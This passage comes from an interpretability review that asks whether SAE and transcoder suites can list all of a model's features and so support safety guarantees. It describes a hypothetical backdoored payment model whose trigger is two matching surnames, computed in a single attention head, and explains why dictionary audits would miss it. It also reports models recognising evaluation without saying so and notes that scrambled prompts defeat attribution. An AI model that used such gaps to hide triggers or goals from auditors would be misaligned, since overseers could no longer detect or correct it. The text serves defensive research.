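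McDougall and colleagues ran into this repetition when they built dictionaries that span several layers. They first tried combining latents from single-layer SAEs, but many of these latents represented more or less the same concept at different layers. They then went through the layers in order and, for each latent they kept, excluded the most similar latents in later layers.

Separate dictionaries can also miss a feature that is spread across layers, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. Suppose the MLPs in five layers each add a small part of the same direction. Their sum may be large in the residual stream, but each MLP's dictionary receives only one part, which may be too weak to justify an active latent. He et al. suspect that this is why Llama Scope's residual-stream SAEs generally outperform its SAEs on attention and MLP outputs.

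Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders address the problem by sharing latents between layers. In the crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues trained, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct it at that layer and later ones. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLPs:

ŷₗ = Σₖ Wₖ→ₗ aₖ, for all layers k up to and including l

Here ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer l, aₖ holds the activations of the latents that read from layer k, and Wₖ→ₗ is the matrix that turns those activations into a contribution to layer l.

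A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer, so the number of matrices grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. The transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base need 666. With 32,768 latents per layer, that makes about 89 billion decoder weights, more than ten times the size of the model. This helps explain why Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for models of up to a billion parameters, and why its crosscoders reconstruct four layers instead of all.

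Where cross-layer transcoders exist, they give simpler attribution graphs than single-layer transcoders do. On a prompt about an invented organisation's acronym, McDougall and colleagues needed fewer latents with cross-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence in Gemma 3 1B.

But the simpler graph may leave out real steps. Suppose a model recognises a city in layer 5 and uses that in layer 10 to work out the country. A cross-layer transcoder could have one latent that reads "city" in layer 5 and writes "country" into the output of layer 10. This uses one fewer active latent, but the graph omits the second step. In the best transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained, an average of only 0.90 latents read from the last layer at each token, compared with 14.36 from layer 16. Latents from earlier layers partly reconstruct the last layer's output, although the model computes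 that output in the last layer.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds preliminary evidence from two small cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). This would be consistent with latents taking shortcuts that the model doesn't, but the researchers did not directly test the effect of such latents.

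### What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error is often large enough to matter. Replacing the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with a reconstruction from Llama Scope's wider SAE raised the model's loss by 0.162, so the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 15%.

Much of the error is systematic. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used a linear regression on the original activation to predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, whereas accidents of training would affect different tokens each time.

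The half of the error that the researchers couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the half they could, and SAEs trained on it performed worse. A wider dictionary of the same kind may therefore recover some of the predictable half but leave much of the unpredictable half. That unpredictable half still accounted for a proportional share of the rise in the model's loss.

Luo and colleagues later traced some of the error to content from earlier in the document. But predicting the error with a linear regression doesn't mean we understand it, because the regression can draw on thousands of coordinates, none of which needs to correspond to a concept.

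### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In an attribution graph, the missing part appears as error nodes, one for each layer and token. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward to it stops there, as in the multiple-choice example from Kamath and colleagues.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both come from Ameisen and colleagues:

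- The completeness score looks at single steps. For each node, it measures the share of incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that matter more to the answer.
- The replacement score looks at whole paths. It traces influence back from the answer and measures the share that reaches the prompt's tokens without ending in an error node.

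The replacement score is lower because losses build up along a path. If 90% of the influence at each step comes from latents or tokens, a five-step path keeps only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of its influence.

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the active latents in a cross-layer transcoder. Their own method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 strongest latents across all 36 layers, so that difficult layers can have more. Per-Layer TopK keeps 10 in each layer. BatchTopK shares a budget across layers and all tokens in a training batch.

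| Method | Active latents per token, all layers | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best method, 38% of the influence on the answer traces back to error nodes. Reconstruction error also varies across layers. With 10 latents in each layer, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK lowered FVU by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in those middle layers.

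The scores also leave out some of the hardest material. The graphs replace only the MLPs, so errors in describing attention don't count. None of the 100 test prompts has a next token that already appeared in its text. This rules out prompts where the model must repeat a name, like the one about Aunt Sally, which depend heavily on attention.

### Transcoders compared with neurons

Since dictionaries introduce errors, some researchers have gone back to analyzing the model's own neurons. A graph that includes all the neurons needs no error nodes for the MLPs. The usual objection is that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things and that an explanation would require too many neurons.

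In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues tested the second part of this objection. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb must agree with the right noun. They ranked the neurons by their influence on the verb, kept the top ones and set the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Circuits made from Llama Scope's MLP latents were no smaller or more accurate, even though they could include the error terms.

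Arora and colleagues made two changes that explain why earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries. They used the neurons' activations instead of the MLP's output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and they used a better method to estimate each neuron's influence. Their main test covers only one grammatical skill, though, and a small circuit is not necessarily easy to interpret.

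*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, more broadly compares transcoders with MLPs that keep only their most active neurons at each token, about as many as a transcoder has active latents. Sparsifying the MLPs this way worked badly on its own, with an FVU above 1. The sparsified MLPs preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did only after the researchers trained a single linear map to correct the output. Even then, their FVU was much higher than that of transcoders, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

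The researchers also checked whether transcoders reproduce how MLPs respond to small changes in their input. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder from Gemma Scope 2 scored about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means its responses perfectly match the MLP's. The latents that closely matched single neurons scored just as well on their own, while the remaining latents alone scored only about 0.05.

Transcoders do better than neurons in some respects. The researchers looked for the best latent and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The latent activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. With 10 to 100 active units per layer, graphs built from Gemma Scope 2's transcoders also had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons. A transcoder can provide labels for specific concepts that no single neuron represents, but it is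 less certain that the MLP uses those concepts in its computation.

### Latents that fire on many tokens

Developers also decide which latents to discourage. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with one penalty that keeps the average number of active latents near a target and a second penalty on latents that fire too often. In the residual-stream SAEs, the second penalty removed every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. The original Gemma Scope had a group of latents that fired very often.

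The penalty is used because frequent latents tend to be harder to interpret. In an automated test by McDougall and colleagues on Gemma 3 1B, frequent latents scored slightly lower than rare ones. Llama Scope likewise aimed for fewer than 2% of the latents in each dictionary to fire on more than 10% of tokens.

But some frequent latents reflect something real in the model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, researchers removed the directions of frequent latents from a model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. Few new frequent latents appeared. If such latents were just a by-product of training, the new SAE should have produced them again. The original frequent latents tracked properties such as position, the subject of a passage, parts of speech, and how certain the model was about the next token.

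These properties are likely to be active often. About one word in five in English text is a noun, so a latent for nouns would exceed the 10% limit even if it worked perfectly. As with position, an SAE trained with the penalty could divide nouns among rarer latents, such as one for people and one for places, or leave the general property in the error. McDougall and colleagues don't report which happened. To find out, one could train two SAEs on the same activations, with and without the penalty, and compare how well their latents and their errors predict a token's part of speech.

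## Whether a suite can support a claim to list all of a model's features

Interest in complete lists of features comes largely from a strategy called enumerative safety, which aims to find every feature of a model and check each one, so as to rule out dangerous behaviour that no test has revealed. Ordinary testing can't do this because it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) discusses claims people would like to make about a model, such as that it will never lie or manipulate anyone. These claims concern the worst case on any input, while machine learning normally deals with average performance over a known range of inputs. Olah suggests that a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", which would in some sense cover all of the model's behaviour, but calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

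Earlier work from Olah's group had already noted that the list need not exclude a feature for deception. A model that understands novels and news reports has to represent deception somehow. The useful claim would be that such features play no part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its user. Making that claim requires knowing both the features and how they connect.

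The suites' developers claim much less than a complete list of a model's features. McDougall and colleagues describe dictionaries for "all layers and sub-layers" of Gemma 3, where "all" refers to the locations the dictionaries cover. They call the learned directions latents, not features, and write only that sparse sums can approximate many of a model's activations. The uses they mention, such as detecting hallucinations and debugging unexpected behaviour, don't require a complete list.

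### Three claims about completeness

A statement that a suite is complete could mean any of three things:

- Every chosen site has a dictionary.
- Every feature at those sites has a latent.
- The dictionaries account for every computation in the model.

"Layer-complete" means only that every chosen site has a dictionary, which anyone can check by counting. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with three sites each, so a set of SAEs of one width needs 186 dictionaries, and Gemma Scope 2 includes all of them.

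Nobody can check that every feature has a latent, because there is no independent list of a model's features to compare the latents with. Researchers can still check for particular features, and in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet they found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs.

Even perfect reconstruction would not show that a suite lists all of a model's features. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts, that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. Suppose the direction for "lemon" is the sum of the directions for "yellow" and "sour", and later layers use all three. The vector for a lemon then equals either "lemon" alone or "yellow" plus "sour", and adding all three would give twice that vector. As with "French wine" in the previous section, the sparsity penalty favours activating only "lemon", so the list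 of active latents would omit two features the model uses, even with no reconstruction error.

Listing all of a model's features is different from accounting for all of its computation. A complete list of the features at the covered sites would not include how an attention head compares two tokens. And a graph built from the model's own neurons can account for everything the MLPs do without identifying any features.

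### From a list of latents to a safe model

To get from a list of latents to a conclusion about safety, one needs three premises:

1. Every dangerous property of the model is a feature at a site that the suite covers.
2. The dictionary for that site has a latent for the feature.
3. The latent's label reveals the danger.

If all three premises hold, a model whose list contains no dangerous label has no dangerous property. The omissions described in earlier sections make different premises false.

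| Premise | Omissions that can break it |
|---|---|
| The property is a feature at a covered site | Attention patterns, relations between tokens, distances between tokens, the excluded BOS token, expert routing, recurrent states |
| The dictionary has a latent for it | Reconstruction error, limited width, penalties on latents that fire often |
| The label reveals it | Splitting and absorption, latents whose meaning depends on the text |

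Adding dictionaries at more sites might not be enough, because a model may do something without representing it anywhere. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. An explicit representation is a particular part of a system that stands for something, like a cell in a spreadsheet, while a tacit one exists only in how the whole system behaves. A bacterium acts as if it were trying to maximise its reproductive fitness, but this comes from many separate behaviours, and no part of the bacterium represents the goal.

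The essay also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If it prefers one move because a long search gave better results on average, it may represent the preference explicitly without storing the reasons anywhere in particular. The essay's author would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so the example shows only what is possible in principle. But if a model did pursue a harmful goal tacitly, even a perfect dictionary at every site would have no latent for that goal.

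Average loss can hide missing features, which makes the premise that the dictionary has a latent for each feature seem weaker. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE usually made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that he agreed with the general point, but cautioned that it is difficult to convert loss into computing power this way. Bushnaq also suggested that GPT-4 could lose 95% of its circuits and still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. A dictionary could therefore miss the circuits for a rarely used dangerous ability with little effect on the average loss.

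A dictionary can miss more of the computation on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and random capitals, and the model refused. On the scrambled words, nearly all the nodes in the attribution graph were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusal. They think this is unsurprising for a prompt so unlike the training data. But people who try to misuse a model choose such prompts on purpose, so a dictionary may be least complete on the inputs that matter most for a safety claim.

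A latent's label can be wrong even when the latent exists and the subject is simple. In arithmetic, researchers can learn exactly when a latent fires by running every possible problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several latents by looking only at example texts. They thought one latent represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which is only one way to get such a sum (7 + 8 is another). They expect such mistakes to be much more common among the dozens of latents related to refusal, where nobody can run every case.

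They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Many latents seemed to represent saying "during", but none was active on all twelve prompts, so each must have represented something narrower than its label.

Some latents may have no good label. The essay on the strong feature hypothesis gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a procedure has run. Such a variable plays a simple role in a program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so the texts that activate it would not reveal what it does to someone who didn't already understand the procedure.

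These problems weaken a positive finding much less. If researchers find a latent for a hidden goal and confirm its effects by switching it off, gaps elsewhere in the suite don't make the finding false. The gaps matter when someone argues from the absence of a latent. The essay therefore accepts dictionaries as a tool for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but not as a basis for exhaustive guarantees.

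### A trigger made of two harmless tokens

A hypothetical model reviews payment requests for a company. It rejects suspicious payments unless the requester and the recipient have the same surname, in which case it approves them.

The exception depends on a single attention head, which compares two tokens much as the concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. The head forms its query at the recipient's surname and its key at the requester's. The requester's surname gets a score of 8 if the names match and 0 if they don't. BOS always gets a score of 4, and we can ignore all other tokens. The softmax then gives the requester's surname a weight of 0.98 for a match and 0.02 otherwise. The OV circuit pushes towards approval in proportion to this weight, with a strength of 10 at full weight.

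| Requester | Recipient | Attention weight | Push towards approval | Decision on a suspicious payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak | Novak | 0.98 | 9.8 | Approve |
| Novak | Reyes | 0.02 | 0.2 | Reject |
| Reyes | Novak | 0.02 | 0.2 | Reject |
| Reyes | Reyes | 0.98 | 9.8 | Approve |

At the two surnames, before the head acts, a perfect SAE would have latents such as "Novak", "surname" and "person requesting a payment". All of them are harmless, and none predicts the decision. Each surname, at either position, occurs in one approved payment and one rejected payment. The decision depends on whether the two names are equal, which the model computes inside the QK circuit, where the suites have no dictionary.

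A defender of the suite could correctly reply, as with relations between tokens, that the comparison can affect the decision only by changing the residual stream. After the head has acted, the vector at the recipient's surname includes the push towards approval, so a researcher could find the difference there by running the model on a matching and a non-matching pair of names.

The reply guarantees that a trace exists, but not that the list of latents reveals the rule. There are several ways in which it might not:

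- The head may push in the same direction that the model uses for ordinary approvals. A latent labelled "payment approved" would then fire. The label would be accurate, and an honest model would have the same latent.
- The dictionary may have a latent for "same surname as before". That also looks harmless, since any model that reads about families could use it. The danger is in its connection to approval.
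- Matching surnames may be so rare in the dictionary's training texts that it never learned a latent for the result, which then ends up in the reconstruction error.

QK attributions could reveal the comparison, but they explain one prompt at a time, so a researcher would first need a prompt with matching surnames. Anyone who tried that prompt with an obviously suspicious payment would see the model approve it without needing the attributions. The researcher could instead search the weights of every head for signs of matching, such as positive eigenvalues. This requires no prompt, but it would also find the many heads that match tokens for harmless reasons, such as induction heads.

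### Latents that stay inactive

The head in this example could also cause an approval by preventing a rejection. Suppose the model has a latent for suspicious payments that normally leads to a rejection, and the head suppresses it when the surnames match. The trace in the residual stream is then a missing activation, so a list of the latents active on that prompt would contain nothing alarming.

Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Latents for familiar people or for questions with known answers suppress latents for being unable to answer a question. To explain why the model invents an answer, one has to know why the "can't answer" latents were off. Attribution graphs include only active latents by default, so they leave out this suppression.

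The researchers found the suppressed latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examining the latents active for at least one of the two. This method requires knowing which comparison to make. Otherwise, the candidates are tens of millions of inactive latents, compared with around a hundred active ones at each token. Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active latents one at a time and looking for others that become active as a result.

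Studying the dictionary's weights instead of individual prompts does not avoid the difficulty. Researchers would like to discard strong but meaningless connections between latents that are never active together. But if one latent always suppresses another, those two are never active together, so the same filter would discard the connection that causes the suppression.

### Whether a dictionary imitates the mechanism

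A dictionary that replaces part of a model can produce the right output by a different mechanism. For example, an MLP might compute the absolute value of a number, while the transcoder that replaces it was trained only on positive numbers. The transcoder can reach zero training error by learning to copy its input, but given −3 it outputs −3, where the MLP outputs 3. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely a replacement's mechanism matches the original's, and they point out that zero training error would not guarantee it.

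An attribution graph's version of the model reproduces the original's output exactly on the prompt in question, but only because the researchers add the recorded errors back in. They therefore tested it by making the same change to the activations in both versions and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but had a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and clearly worse at predicting their size, possibly because the graph's version of the model leaves out changes in normalisation.

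The graphs ranked influences better. When the researchers switched off one latent and measured the change in another, the changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. So the graphs are a useful guide to which latents affect which, but they predict distant effects poorly. The replacement is much less exact without the recorded errors. The largest set of cross-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, which did not include prompts where the model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

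Cross-layer transcoders may also be unfaithful to the model by taking shortcuts. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from single-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and then Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other from layer to layer. Cross-layer transcoders reduce the repeated Copenhagen latents to a few in the first layer. If the original model does strengthen these representations back and forth across layers, the shorter graph omits that part of its computation.

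McDougall and colleagues gave a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries an extra round of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions. This favours latents that matter for the output, whereas training on reconstruction alone does not. It can't ensure faithfulness, because different mechanisms can lead to the same prediction. The example with absolute values would also pass a test based on predictions if all the test inputs were positive.

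### Whether completeness is worth pursuing

Some researchers think better dictionaries can fill the gaps. OpenMOSS takes this approach to attention with its complete replacement models, and Ameisen and colleagues call finding the right way to explain attention one of the most important directions for future work. In the payment example, a dictionary that represents queries and keys could contain the comparison of surnames. But it would have to reproduce the computation that determines where the model attends, and Lorsa's learned attention patterns don't guarantee that.

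Goodfire has proposed splitting a model's weights into components that must add up to the original weights, so a full decomposition would include the query and key matrices. Researchers would still have to work out what each component does, and their labels could be wrong here too. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that such methods had seen initial success in small-scale settings.

Cammarata, another Goodfire researcher, doubts that models need decomposing at all. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that the neurons themselves are mostly understandable. A list of neurons is guaranteed to be complete because a model has a fixed number of them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these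 numbers depend on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one counts. Even the small remainder matters for a guarantee that every feature is listed, because 2–4% of a million neurons is 20,000 to 40,000. A list of neurons also leaves the attention heads unexplained, because the neurons are in the MLPs.

In a pseudonymous reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that interpretability research was originally meant, in part, to anticipate problems in situations nobody had foreseen. That is difficult with any labelled list of neurons or latents, because the labels come from texts somebody has already collected.

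The two companies behind much of this research have moved away from complete explanation. At Google DeepMind, a progress update that Kramár co-wrote announced in its title that the team was "deprioritising SAE research" after negative results on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) then described a wider change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Five of the six researchers who wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper also co-wrote it. This is consistent with their reason for releasing the suite, which was to help other researchers study models and not to work towards a full inventory. A talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, begins with Anthropic's work on one specific question about one model, whether a Claude model could tell that it was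 being tested.

Anthropic's team announced a similar shift in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Another is the need to investigate past incidents of model misbehaviour.

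One of Anthropic's newer tools, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), uses no dictionary. One language model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and another learns to reconstruct the vector from the description. A sentence can express a relation, such as two surnames being the same, more easily than a list of separate latents can. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods, which was important because the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

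*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that, with these tools, nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may make up the thoughts it is supposed to report. It also argues that work that mainly improves understanding tends to disappear once a field judges its methods by their results on practical tasks. That concern has some force here, because a practical tool can succeed by finding some dangerous behaviours, but only a nearly complete account of the model could show that there are no others.

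The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, hopes to make claims about unseen behaviour in a different way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as a model acquires it during training, then use that structure to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, even if no failure has been observed. In the payment example, the estimate would have to reflect the comparison of surnames, but nobody would need to find that comparison by reading through a list of features. The method is still only hoped for, and Winer presents several of its main ingredients as unsolved problems.
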